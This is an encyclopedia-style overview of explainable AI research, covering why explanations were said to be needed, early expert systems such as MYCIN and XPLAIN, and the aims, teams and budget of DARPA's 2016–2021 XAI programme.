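# Explainable AI as a research field: why it was said to be needed, who paid for it and how its disciplines met

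## What explainable AI is and the needs given for it

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into making the decisions and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Those people may be the engineers who build a system, the staff who work with it, the officials who inspect it, or members of the public affected by its output. Most of the work comes from computer science, with contributions from psychology, philosophy, law and the study of how people use computers.

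Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea of explainable AI to 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed programs that would reason in a formal language people could follow. They date the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counted publications in a large database and found that techniques for explaining models spread through the research community only from 2017. By then, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had announced a programme called Explainable AI.

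Papers, funding calls and laws give many reasons why people need explanations of AI systems. These reasons are stated needs, whether or not anyone has tested them. They are easier to compare using a single example, and the most common one in the literature is a refused loan. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes an applicant from a German data set of past loans who asked for 5,096 Deutsche marks over 48 months. A model put the likelihood of credit risk at 70%, and the bank refused the loan because its limit for approval was 25%.

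### Opaque models and two ways to explain a decision

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose workings people cannot follow by inspecting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a bank with such a model. It adds up the results of several hundred decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the applicant's details, to produce one score. An engineer can print every tree and check every sum, but nobody can hold several hundred trees in mind and say why a particular applicant came out at 70%. Lenders' models are also often proprietary, as *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) points out, and an applicant cannot inspect a proprietary model even if it is simple.

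An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to understand directly. One example is a rule list, in which the rule that produces a decision is also the reason for it. A lender's list might refuse any applicant who has no savings and wants a loan longer than 36 months, then refuse any remaining applicant who has missed two payments, and approve the rest.

A post-hoc explanation leaves the opaque model unchanged and uses a separate method to explain its output afterwards. One well-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), approximates the model locally. It creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's details, records the opaque model's score for each, and fits a simple model to those scores. The simple model's weights show which details mattered most for very similar applicants. For images, a common tool is the saliency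 map, which highlights the parts of the picture where a change would most affect the output.

A local approximation can misdescribe the model it explains because it is a second model, whereas a rule list is itself the model. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026), who work at the Bank of England, tested how accurately explanation methods rank inputs by importance. They generated artificial data with 50 inputs whose true importance they knew, fitted four kinds of model, and applied four explanation methods, including LIME. When the inputs were independent of one another, every method recovered the true ranking almost perfectly. When the inputs were mildly correlated, as loan amount and monthly repayment are in real credit data, typical agreement with the true ranking fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and some important inputs dropped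 out of the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the formula behind the data, not with each fitted model, so part of the disagreement may come from models that used one input as a stand-in for another, which a good explanation ought to report. Even so, a bank that tells our applicant that the length of the loan was the single strongest reason should be less sure of this than its letter implies.

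Post-hoc methods remain attractive largely because of the accuracy–explainability trade-off, the claim that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain.

The field has no settled vocabulary. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led to that output. According to the paper, the US standards institute NIST reverses the two meanings.

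### The needs that authors state

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), an often-cited survey, gave four reasons for wanting explanations: to justify a decision, to control a system, to improve it, and to learn from it.

Justification concerns the person affected by the decision and anyone who might challenge it on that person's behalf. The bank has to show that its refusal rested on reasons it can defend. Adadi and Berrada say that explanations give auditors what they need and give an organisation a way to prove that its decisions are fair. The idea began outside AI. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) recounts that US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, partly because legislators thought that a lender who must explain a refusal is less likely to discriminate.

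Control means catching and correcting errors in a system already in use. If the bank's model starts refusing everyone who has recently moved house, somebody needs to notice and step in. Improvement means making the next version better. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) describes a lending model made of readable rules. One rule, learned from past loans, counted against applicants whose information the lender had verified. This made no sense, which gave the developers a reason to check their data.

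Learning from models is the need that scientists feel most. A model may have found a pattern in lending or medicine that no expert had noticed, but the pattern may also be misleading. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have put patients with asthma in danger.

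Many authors add trust to these four. The DARPA programme adopted a more careful version, appropriate trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. This applies above all to the end user, the person who relies on the output at work, here the loan officer. An officer who accepts every recommendation trusts the model too much, and one who ignores them all gets no benefit from it. To judge case by case, the officer needs a mental model, a personal picture of how the system works. Researchers can test people's mental models by asking them to predict what the system will do. This fits one long-standing view in the psychology of explanation, reviewed in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), that people seek explanations to build a stable picture they can use for prediction and control. To find out whether explanations produce appropriate trust,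 researchers need a user study, an experiment in which people work with the system both with and without explanations.

Plain "trust" is a much looser aim. In *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020) found 221 articles from 2016 to 2020 and kept 64 that discussed why explanation is needed. They found that trust was a major motive, and that most of the technical papers assumed more transparency would bring more understanding and therefore more trust. They left out papers that presented a method without discussing the need for it, so we cannot tell from their review how many researchers gave no real reason.

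Barredo Arrieta and colleagues made a rough count of the literature by sorting it under nine goals. Their table lists more than a hundred works under "informativeness", which mostly means extracting information about how a model works inside. It lists fourteen under fairness and nine under trustworthiness, although several authors call trust the primary aim. The philosopher Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, writes instead that most of the research effort goes into helping interested parties judge whether a decision is justified, with control and improvement as secondary aims. The two accounts cannot be compared directly, because the nine goals do not include justification. But *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) notes that many methods were developed mainly to help developers and researchers inspect their own models, which fits the count better than it fits Zerilli's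 account. Applicants refused by an AI system probably figured more in the arguments for the field than in the design of its tools.

### When a system needs explaining at all

Many systems give no explanation for what they do, and people don't object. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists machines that sort mail by postal code, servers that choose advertisements and systems that keep aircraft from colliding. Either mistakes do little harm, or engineers have studied and tested the problem so thoroughly that people accept the results.

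Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanation matters when the goal cannot be fully specified. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty. A bank with few past loans is uncertain about its default rate, but it can calculate how far off its estimate might be. A bank that wants to lend fairly can forbid the model to use sex or ethnic origin, but it cannot list in advance every detail that might act as a substitute for them, or write a formula that captures all it means by "fair". No test score will then show whether the model meets the goal, so someone has to examine the model's reasoning.

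They say the same thing happens when engineers cannot list every way a complex machine might fail, or when a system optimizes a measurable stand-in for the real aim. A clinical system might choose the drug that best controls cholesterol without accounting for whether the patient will keep taking it. Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accuracy, can also conflict, so that someone has to balance them case by case.

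According to this argument, explanations are needed when researchers lack a formal definition of what they want, a condition that many later statements of the argument omit. If researchers find such a definition, they can measure what they want directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that work on fairness and privacy flourished once researchers had formal definitions, without any help from interpretability. The argument gives weaker support for the claim that explanations meet the need. An explanation reveals a gap in the stated goal only if it describes the model correctly and the reader notices what is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations one way of making such gaps visible and ask for experiments to find out which kinds work.

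Lipton had started from much the same premise a year earlier, in a paper for a workshop in New York. He wrote that people ask for interpretability when a model's test score does not capture what they care about once the model is in use. But he was more sceptical, concluding that people used "interpretability" for several different aims, and that a method that serves one may do nothing for another. These aims were trust, clues about causes, good performance in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair decisions.

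Lipton found the word "interpretable" just as loose when researchers applied it to models. It could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, that mathematicians can prove how the training procedure behaves, or that the model comes with post-hoc explanations. Lipton disputed the common claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He argued that it depends on the meaning. The mathematics of training a linear model is well understood, but nobody could step through a credit model with thousands of specially constructed inputs, and a long enough list of rules can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network.

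Lipton's warning about post-hoc explanations applies directly to the loan, because a bank that tuned its letters until applicants stopped complaining might end up with letters that are plausible but false. People also explain themselves after the fact, and not always truthfully. Lipton cites reports that admissions officers' talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He wanted any paper that claims interpretability to define the term and, if it offers post-hoc explanations, to show evidence that they achieve a stated purpose. This modest standard is useful for judging the programmes and prizes that followed.

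### One refused loan, four audiences

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, a language model writes the letter that the applicant from the German data would receive. The letter gives the 48-month term as the main reason for the decision, compared with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants, and suggests asking for a smaller sum. This partly answers one of the two questions that *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) attributes to people in this position, namely what they could do differently next time. A counterfactual explanation would answer it more exactly by naming the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as a specific shorter term.

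The applicant's other question is whether the bank treated them fairly. They cannot tell from a letter about their own case, because they would need to know how the model treats other people. When some women received lower Apple Card limits in 2019 than men with similar profiles, people noticed the pattern only by comparing their limits.

The loan officer has to decide whether to accept the recommendation. Knowing that a shorter loan would have been approved does not show whether refusing the longer one was sensible. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, who built a set of explanation tools at IBM, propose showing the officer similar applicants from the records and what the bank decided about them. An experienced officer can then compare the current applicant with those earlier ones.

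Developers want explanations mainly for testing and debugging, according to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018). They need to know where the model's answers are uncertain and whether any input has an effect that makes no sense, like the rule about verified information. Most of this would mean little to the applicant, and a simple letter about one loan could easily hide the fault a developer is looking for.

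The regulator needs to know how the model behaves as a whole, whether it complies with the law, and what it will do when conditions change. Jung and Bracke (2019), then at the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, trained a complex model on data from six million British mortgages and compared it with a simpler one. With a few exceptions, the main drivers of default were very similar in both, but the models responded differently to interest rates. Predicted risk followed a straight line as the rate changed in the simpler model, while in the complex one it moved up and down irregularly, and nobody could extend that pattern to rates outside the data without testing them. A regulator who saw only a list of the main drivers would have missed this difference and might have been reassured.

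The four therefore need explanations that differ in scope and technical detail. The applicant and the officer need an account of one case, the regulator needs an account of the whole model, and the developer needs both. A practical answer is to write several explanations for different audiences, as Davis, Lo and colleagues (2022) did in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* for loan companies, regulators, applicants and data scientists.

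Conflicting interests are harder to deal with. An applicant who knows how the score works can raise it without becoming any more likely to repay. Lipton gives the example of a borrower who asks for a higher credit limit but spends no more than before, which lowers the ratio of debt to available credit. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, note that a lender may therefore not want its system to be too clear to applicants. They also count past borrowers, whose records trained the model, as a party with interests of its own. Showing a loan officer similar cases helps the officer, but the borrowers in those cases may not want their records shown.

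The bank may also prefer a flattering account of its decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study in which legal experts judged explanations for a loan applicant, assumed that the bank gives its explanations voluntarily and truthfully. That assumption is reasonable in an experiment, but a regulator could hardly make it.

### How money reaches a research field

How a funder spends its money affects which needs researchers take up. In a managed programme, an agency sets the goals, picks teams to meet them and checks their progress against a timetable, and it can change or stop the work. DARPA ran its programme this way, and asked for models that stay accurate while people can understand and appropriately trust them.

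An open call for grants lets researchers decide more for themselves. The funder may name a topic, but applicants write their own research questions. Expert reviewers rank the proposals, and the winners then work for some years with fairly little interference. Public money of this kind partly funded Schwalbe and Finzel's survey, through a German project on a transparent medical assistant that ran from 2018 to 2021. In a joint call, several national funders run one competition and each pays the partners from its own country, which makes it easier to form an international team.

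The sponsor of a prize publishes a problem, often with data, and pays for results. Anyone may enter at their own expense. A prize can attract people who would never apply for a grant, but the sponsor has to decide how to judge the entries, and a good explanation is much harder to score than a correct prediction. The most relevant prize here came from the credit-scoring company FICO, which already had a commercial interest in explainability. Lipton noted that the company used a simple type of model for credit scores and cited interpretability as a reason.

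### The cases in order of date

- **1970s to 2004:** Researchers build expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and try to make them explain their conclusions. The abbreviation XAI appears at the end of this period.
- **2016:** DARPA announces its programme, which runs until 2021. Lipton presents his paper at a workshop on human interpretability in machine learning, one of several meetings where the disciplines try to find common ground.
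- **2017:** China's government publishes a national plan for AI that also promotes explainable AI, according to *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (2021), a review of explainable AI for industrial maintenance.
- **May 2018:** The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation takes effect. Researchers have by then already named a "right to explanation" under the new rules as a reason for wanting explanations, Lipton in 2016 and Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017.
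- **2018:** FICO's challenge invites researchers to explain a model of credit risk. Civilian public funders, among them the German ministries that supported Schwalbe and Finzel, pay for projects in the years that follow.
- **2026:** Funders support work on the interpretability of large language models, including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the internal computations by which a neural network produces its output.

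## Explanation in expert systems, 1970s to 2004

Researchers built rule-based expert systems that explained their own conclusions more than forty years before DARPA announced its programme in 2016. The best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in 1972 to advise doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to give. Today's researchers would call MYCIN inherently interpretable because anyone could read its rules, but its builders found that the rules still left a lot unexplained.

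### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

A MYCIN rule linked a few conditions to a conclusion and gave a number for the strength of the evidence. For example, if an organism was Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and spherical, one rule counted this as strong evidence, 0.8 on a scale up to 1, that it was *Neisseria*. To identify an organism, the program worked backwards from the rules that could identify it, checking their conditions with other rules or, if it had none, by asking the doctor.

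In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print an exchange that starts with MYCIN's fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, rule 37 gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to a family called the Enterobacteriaceae. The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN replies that rule 3 uses the category to identify the organism. The doctor then asks HOW MYCIN had established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, and it cites rule 27. When the doctor asks how it got the result of the stain, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

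MYCIN kept a tree of its goals and the rules it had tried for each one. It answered WHY questions by moving up the tree and HOW questions by moving down. Its rules were built from only 60 basic expressions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule it had used into English. MYCIN's explanations therefore came from the same rules as its advice, unlike explanations from LIME.

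MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's book about the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At a weekly meeting, the team realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW. The team could not remember when they first thought of explanation as a research problem, but they recalled being influenced by a 1973 essay by Gorry, whose group at MIT had written a program that used decision analysis to give good advice on kidney failure. Gorry argued that experts could use and improve such programs only if the programs gave reasons in terms a doctor could understand.

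### Rules that did not justify themselves

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay about a single rule, which kept the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. It is correct because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could give the right advice without this information, so its rules left it out, and a doctor who asked about this rule could only get the rule itself back.

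The gap became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. Under one rule, *E. coli* and two similar bacteria are possible causes of bacterial meningitis if the patient is taking steroids. A student needs to know that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection, but the experts who wrote the rule had not recorded this.

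They also had not recorded any plan behind the order of the questions. When a rule listed meningitis before bacterial infection, its author had chosen that order, but the program had no access to the reason. Nobody had chosen the order of the rules themselves, since MYCIN tried them by number. If a student asked why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer could be that rule 535 comes before rule 543.

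Clancey argued against fixing this by rewriting the rules to include every causal step. A doctor usually cannot confirm each step in a patient, and experts skip most of them in ordinary cases, so a program that checked them all would diagnose poorly. It is also unclear where to stop, because a full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the chemistry of molecular bonds. Even the physicians who followed the rules often could not say why the rules were correct, or gave slow and tentative reasons.

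Clancey proposed storing the reasons for the rules separately and using them when somebody asked. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For a rule about alcoholism, it explained that an alcoholic patient may breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into the lungs, carrying bacteria with them, and has weaker defences against infection. In 1993 he still defended the separation, but he no longer believed that a rule has one objective justification. He thought it would be more useful to record why people had designed the rule and where the earlier version had failed. If he had been able to start again, he would have asked students to find patients on whom MYCIN failed and to explain the failures.

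### Programs that recorded their design

William Swartout met the same problem at MIT with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. The program produced explanations by translating its code into English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* shows what a doctor would read about calcium: if the level in the blood was above 10, the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons. Some of this was bookkeeping for the computer, and none of it explained why high calcium requires a smaller dose. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

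His solution, XPLAIN, wrote the advice program itself and recorded how it did so. The developer supplied medical facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis can each make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. They also supplied general principles, such as lowering the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that worsens its harmful effects. XPLAIN started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals by matching principles to facts. The principle about harmful effects matched both low potassium and high calcium, so the finished program checked for both. The record was a tree that connected each check to the principle and facts that had produced it.

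When the finished program requested the potassium level and the doctor typed "why?", it could use this tree to answer. It replied that it was anticipating digitalis poisoning, and that low potassium and digitalis both increase the risk of the dangerous rhythm, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the doctor asked the same question about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer noting the similarity to potassium.

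Swartout continued this work at the University of Southern California with Neches and Moore. Their paper *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* added a second argument for recording design reasons: developers struggle to maintain a system without them. The result was a framework called Explainable Expert Systems, which *Explanations in knowledge systems* (Swartout, Paris and Moore, 1991) describes as part of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative.

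Its main prototype advised programmers on improving code written in LISP. In an example from *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris's final report to DARPA, the system recommends that a user replace the command setq with setf. The user asks why, and the system replies that the change makes the program easier to maintain. When the user asks why again, the system explains why setf is easier to maintain, which is what most people would want to know at that point. It says that setf works with more kinds of variable. MYCIN would instead have moved up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to make the program maintainable. The prototype could answer as it did because it kept a record of its own explanations and what each part was for. When the user replied "Huh?" to a definition, it gave examples.

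### Stated needs, sponsors and evidence

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Acceptance by doctors was the reason researchers gave most often. The team argued that physicians must understand why the program recommends a treatment because they are morally and legally responsible for it. The team later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant. The survey is good evidence of what doctors said they wanted, but not of whether explanations would have led them to use the system or treat patients better.

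The National Library of Medicine, part of the US National Institutes of Health, helped to pay for XPLAIN. The Office of Naval Research supported Clancey's analysis in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* through its programme on personnel and training. The contract, listed in Clancey (1982), was for $396,325 and began in March 1979. Clancey had been working on explanation and teaching for several years by then, so the Navy probably chose a project that already suited its needs rather than turning explanation research towards teaching.

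These projects produced very little evidence on whether explanations helped anyone. In spring 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the old digitalis program and ask their questions aloud. He answered them himself and recorded the sessions. The users asked how the program worked, why its advice was reasonable, and what its own questions meant. He did not formally analyze the sessions, and XPLAIN did not address the third kind of question. To show that XPLAIN gave better explanations, he printed its explanations for comparison with the old program's. Paris's list of the DARPA project's achievements includes three demonstration-size systems, 34 publications and several outside users of the software, but no user study. MYCIN did go through formal evaluations, which Clancey cites as evidence that it diagnosed well.

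Swartout argued that explanations can help a user notice when an expert system is working outside its narrow speciality, which is close to what DARPA later called appropriate trust. A user study would have been especially valuable for testing this claim, and could have given doctors some cases that the program was bound to get wrong. Other groups may have run such experiments, but the best-known systems of the period became models for later work without being tested this way.

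### Why the work receded

Research on explanation shrank in the 1990s but did not stop. One common account is that expert systems were brittle, meaning that they failed on problems slightly outside their speciality. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, acknowledged complaints that the systems had raised unrealistic expectations, but they also thought that a narrow focus was often why a system succeeded. If customers lost interest in expert systems, they no longer needed the explanations either.

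A second account of the loss of interest is that AI moved towards statistical learning. MYCIN and XPLAIN could explain themselves because people had written their rules and principles in a form that a program could translate. A model that learns numerical weights from data has nothing comparable to translate. This explains why researchers could not simply reuse the old methods, but not why they lost interest in explanation. Learned models are harder to understand, so they should have made explanation more urgent, and eventually they did. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021), which Clancey co-wrote, describes explainable AI as having "re-emerged" in response to modern machine learning. *Asking Why in AI* likewise argues that the basic problems are old and that the earlier work could still help.

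Large programmes also ended. The publications in Paris's final report run to 1993, which fits the timing, but nothing in the report suggests that DARPA was dissatisfied with the explanations.

Evidence from explanation research suggests that development effort probably mattered too. By 1990 almost all commercial tools for building expert systems offered traces in the style of MYCIN, even though Clancey had shown what these lacked. Traces took little extra work because they reused the system's rules. The better method, recording the reasons behind a system, stayed in prototypes. It required developers to write down far more knowledge, in a special form, before the system could do anything.

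### A training game and the abbreviation XAI

Schwalbe and Finzel trace the abbreviation XAI to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), although van Lent and his co-authors use it without claiming to have invented it. The paper describes Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that the University of Southern California and a games company built to train US Army captains. The player commands about 120 computer-controlled soldiers in a town. The Army paid for the work and later funded a second version with Singapore's armed forces. Van Lent and his co-authors name MYCIN and Explainable Expert Systems among the models for their system.

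They gave a new reason for needing explanations. A captain's order passed through several layers of software before any soldier moved, and a player who could not follow the process might conclude that orders made no difference, or blame the software for a defeat. After each mission, the player could therefore replay the battle, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon, covering its mission, progress, organisation, casualties and ammunition. The system found the answers in a log of the battle and put them into prepared English sentences. It might report that a platoon was clearing a building in two steps, first securing the perimeter and then assaulting.

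The software could not explain why the perimeter came first because it contained the procedure but not the military reasons for it. MYCIN had likewise contained the tetracycline rule without the medical reasons. Van Lent and colleagues knew the earlier research and considered adding a reason to every task, but judged this "unwieldy". They preferred to generate behaviour from basic principles, much as XPLAIN had done, and left that for future work.

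Early versions also explained what smaller units were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep players' attention on the platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. A developer would want explanations to expose such a fault in the software, but a sponsor training officers in that doctrine had good reason to keep them from its students.

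In 2003 the Army Research Institute asked soldiers what they thought of the game. Of those who had used it on their course, 88% called its realism excellent or adequate and 60% said it had high training value. The results did not cover the explanations, which the developers planned to evaluate separately.

The Army also sponsored a more portable version, which Lane, Core and colleagues described in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*. Players could question individual soldiers on either side. For example, an enemy soldier asked about his health late in a battle replies that he has been killed in action. Answering questions about why things had happened was still a goal for later work. In *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Core, Lane and colleagues complained that designers of military simulators had ignored the lessons of expert systems and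 tied their explanation tools to particular simulations.

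## The DARPA Explainable AI programme, 2016 to 2021

On 10 August 2016, DARPA published a call for research proposals on explainable AI. The next day David Gunning, who managed the programme, briefed researchers who might apply. According to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit, planning began in 2015 and the research ran from 2017 to 2021.

In its 2016 call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA acknowledged the earlier work on expert systems and cited both Swartout, Paris and Moore and the paper on the Army's training game. It wrote that the early systems could show their reasoning but were too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Machine learning worked better but was harder to explain, so the problem was partly a result of AI's success. DARPA also discouraged methods that needed people to write down a lot of knowledge by hand, so it was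 unlikely to fund a new system like XPLAIN.

### The need, as DARPA put it to researchers and to Congress

DARPA wanted to help end users, and the call gave two examples. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that searches large amounts of data, and has to decide which ones deserve more work. Many are false alarms, and the software may get worse as the data change. A test operator tries out a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and decides how to use it in later missions, including some its designers never planned for. DARPA argued that both would decide better if the system explained itself. The MYCIN team had asked 200 physicians what they wanted, but DARPA's account of the need included no survey of analysts or operators, and no case in which one of them had made a mistake for lack of an explanation.

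DARPA gave Congress a slightly different reason. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), DARPA wrote that "developers, users, and senior leaders" need explanations in order to "feel confident enough to deploy and use" AI systems. Such confidence is not quite the same as appropriate trust. If explanations revealed that a drone's software often misjudged distances in fog, operators would rightly stop flying it in fog. The researchers would have done what the call asked, but a senior leader might feel less confident about deploying the drone.

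The stated need for explainable AI also widened once the work was under way. Gunning's programme update of November 2017 listed transport, medicine, finance and law alongside security and the military. DARPA had no responsibility for loan applicants or patients, but the list made it easier for researchers in those areas to cite the programme as a reason for their own work.

### Six questions and three kinds of method

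Gunning's slides for the August briefing show a puzzled user with six questions for an AI system: why it did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands mainly answered the first question, and LIME, which explains one output at a time, goes little further. To answer the questions about success, failure and trust, a system has to give its user a mental model that also works for cases the user has not yet seen. DARPA was less ambitious about the sixth question, how to correct errors. The slides listed error correction as "extra credit", and the satisfied user on a later slide knows why the system made a mistake but does not claim to know how to fix it.

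DARPA suggested three kinds of method and wanted to fund all of them, partly because it assumed that more accurate models tended to be harder to explain and hoped to give future developers a choice. "Deep explanation" meant changing a neural network so that it learned features people could recognise, or training a second network to describe what the first was doing. "Interpretable models" meant models that were understandable by design, such as rule lists or causal models. "Model induction" meant approximating an existing opaque model, and DARPA gave LIME as its example.

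### How the terms produced mixed teams

The call required applicants who wanted to build systems to combine an explainable model with an interface that presented its explanations to an end user. In his slides, Gunning specified that each team would have one lead researcher or group from machine learning and another from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. He expected 8 to 12 such teams, from universities, companies or both, at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. A further team, probably from a university, would work on the psychology of explanation.

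DARPA ruled out ordinary grants and offered contracts and similar agreements, which gave it much more control. Teams had to report on their progress and spending every month, host a DARPA visit at least once a year, attend six programme reviews and hand over their source code. The planned evaluation gave researchers a better reason to cooperate than these requirements, which could not make two groups work together if they preferred to work separately. It would measure how well people worked with the finished system as well as how accurate the model was.

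DARPA chose eleven developer teams and gave the psychology work to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), with partners at Michigan Technological University and the company MacroCognition. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The following table summarises the teams' plans as Gunning and Aha describe them in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). "Analytics" means the analyst's problem of finding important events in images, video and text, and "autonomy" means the operator's problem of managing a system that acts by itself, usually in a simulation.

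| Lead organisation | Problem area | Approach | Early test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Both | Networks that explain themselves, with a model of the user's beliefs to help choose the explanation | Driving, a strategy game, questions about images |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments on a trained network to build a causal model, presented as a story | Pedestrian detection, an Atari game |
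| University of California, Los Angeles | Both | Structured descriptions of a scene, explained in a dialogue | Networks of video cameras, virtual robots |
| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Programs that learn some of their own choices, with pictures and text for people who test them | A purpose-built strategy game |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Autonomy | A layer that translates learned behaviour into terms shared with the user | Simulated drone flights |
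| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | Explanations for systems that learn by trial and error | Atari games, mobile robots |
| SRI International | Analytics | Answers supported by highlighted evidence | Questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN Technologies | Analytics | Neurons matched to concepts such as "wheel" | Questions about images |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Analytics | Probabilistic models that people can inspect and correct | Cooking videos |
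| Texas A&M University | Analytics | Simple models trained to imitate complex ones | News and social media |
| Rutgers University | Analytics | Choosing the training examples that best teach a person how the model behaves | Images and text |

Many of these teams were partnerships. Berkeley worked with Boston University, the University of Amsterdam and the software company Kitware, while the Palo Alto team included the Army Cyber Institute and the University of Edinburgh. Gunning and Aha also say that DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" to reflect its interest in how people understand explanations.

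The schedule had two phases. For the first 18 months, from May 2017, each developer team tested its system on problems it had chosen. For the next 30 months, according to the call, the teams were to compete on common problems set by the evaluator.

### What it cost

DARPA's annual budget books contain a line for the programme. The table combines figures from the February 2018 book and the March 2019 book, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). US fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year, so the first figure covers the period up to September 2017.

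| Fiscal year | Amount ($ million) | Status of the figure | Earlier figure for the same year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.090 | Reported after the year ended | None in these two books |
| 2018 | 17.446 | Reported after the year ended | 18.446, during the year |
| 2019 | 18.830 | Given during the year | 22.000, requested in February 2018 |
| 2020 | 26.050 | Requested | None in these two books |

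The four amounts total about $73 million, but only $28.5 million of that is for years that had already ended when DARPA reported the figures. The 2019 request shrank by more than $3 million within about a year, so the 2020 request is a poor estimate of what DARPA spent that year. The table also leaves out fiscal year 2021, when the programme finished. The amounts are consistent with Gunning's plan, since eleven teams at his expected rates would cost between $8.8 million and $22 million a year, not counting the psychology team and the evaluator.

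The programme's funding was large for research on explanation but very small for DARPA. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* puts the agency's total 2021 budget at $3.50 billion, and the 2020 request for explainable AI was less than 1% of that. The request was the largest of eight for 2020 in its part of the budget, a group of projects on AI and human-machine cooperation.

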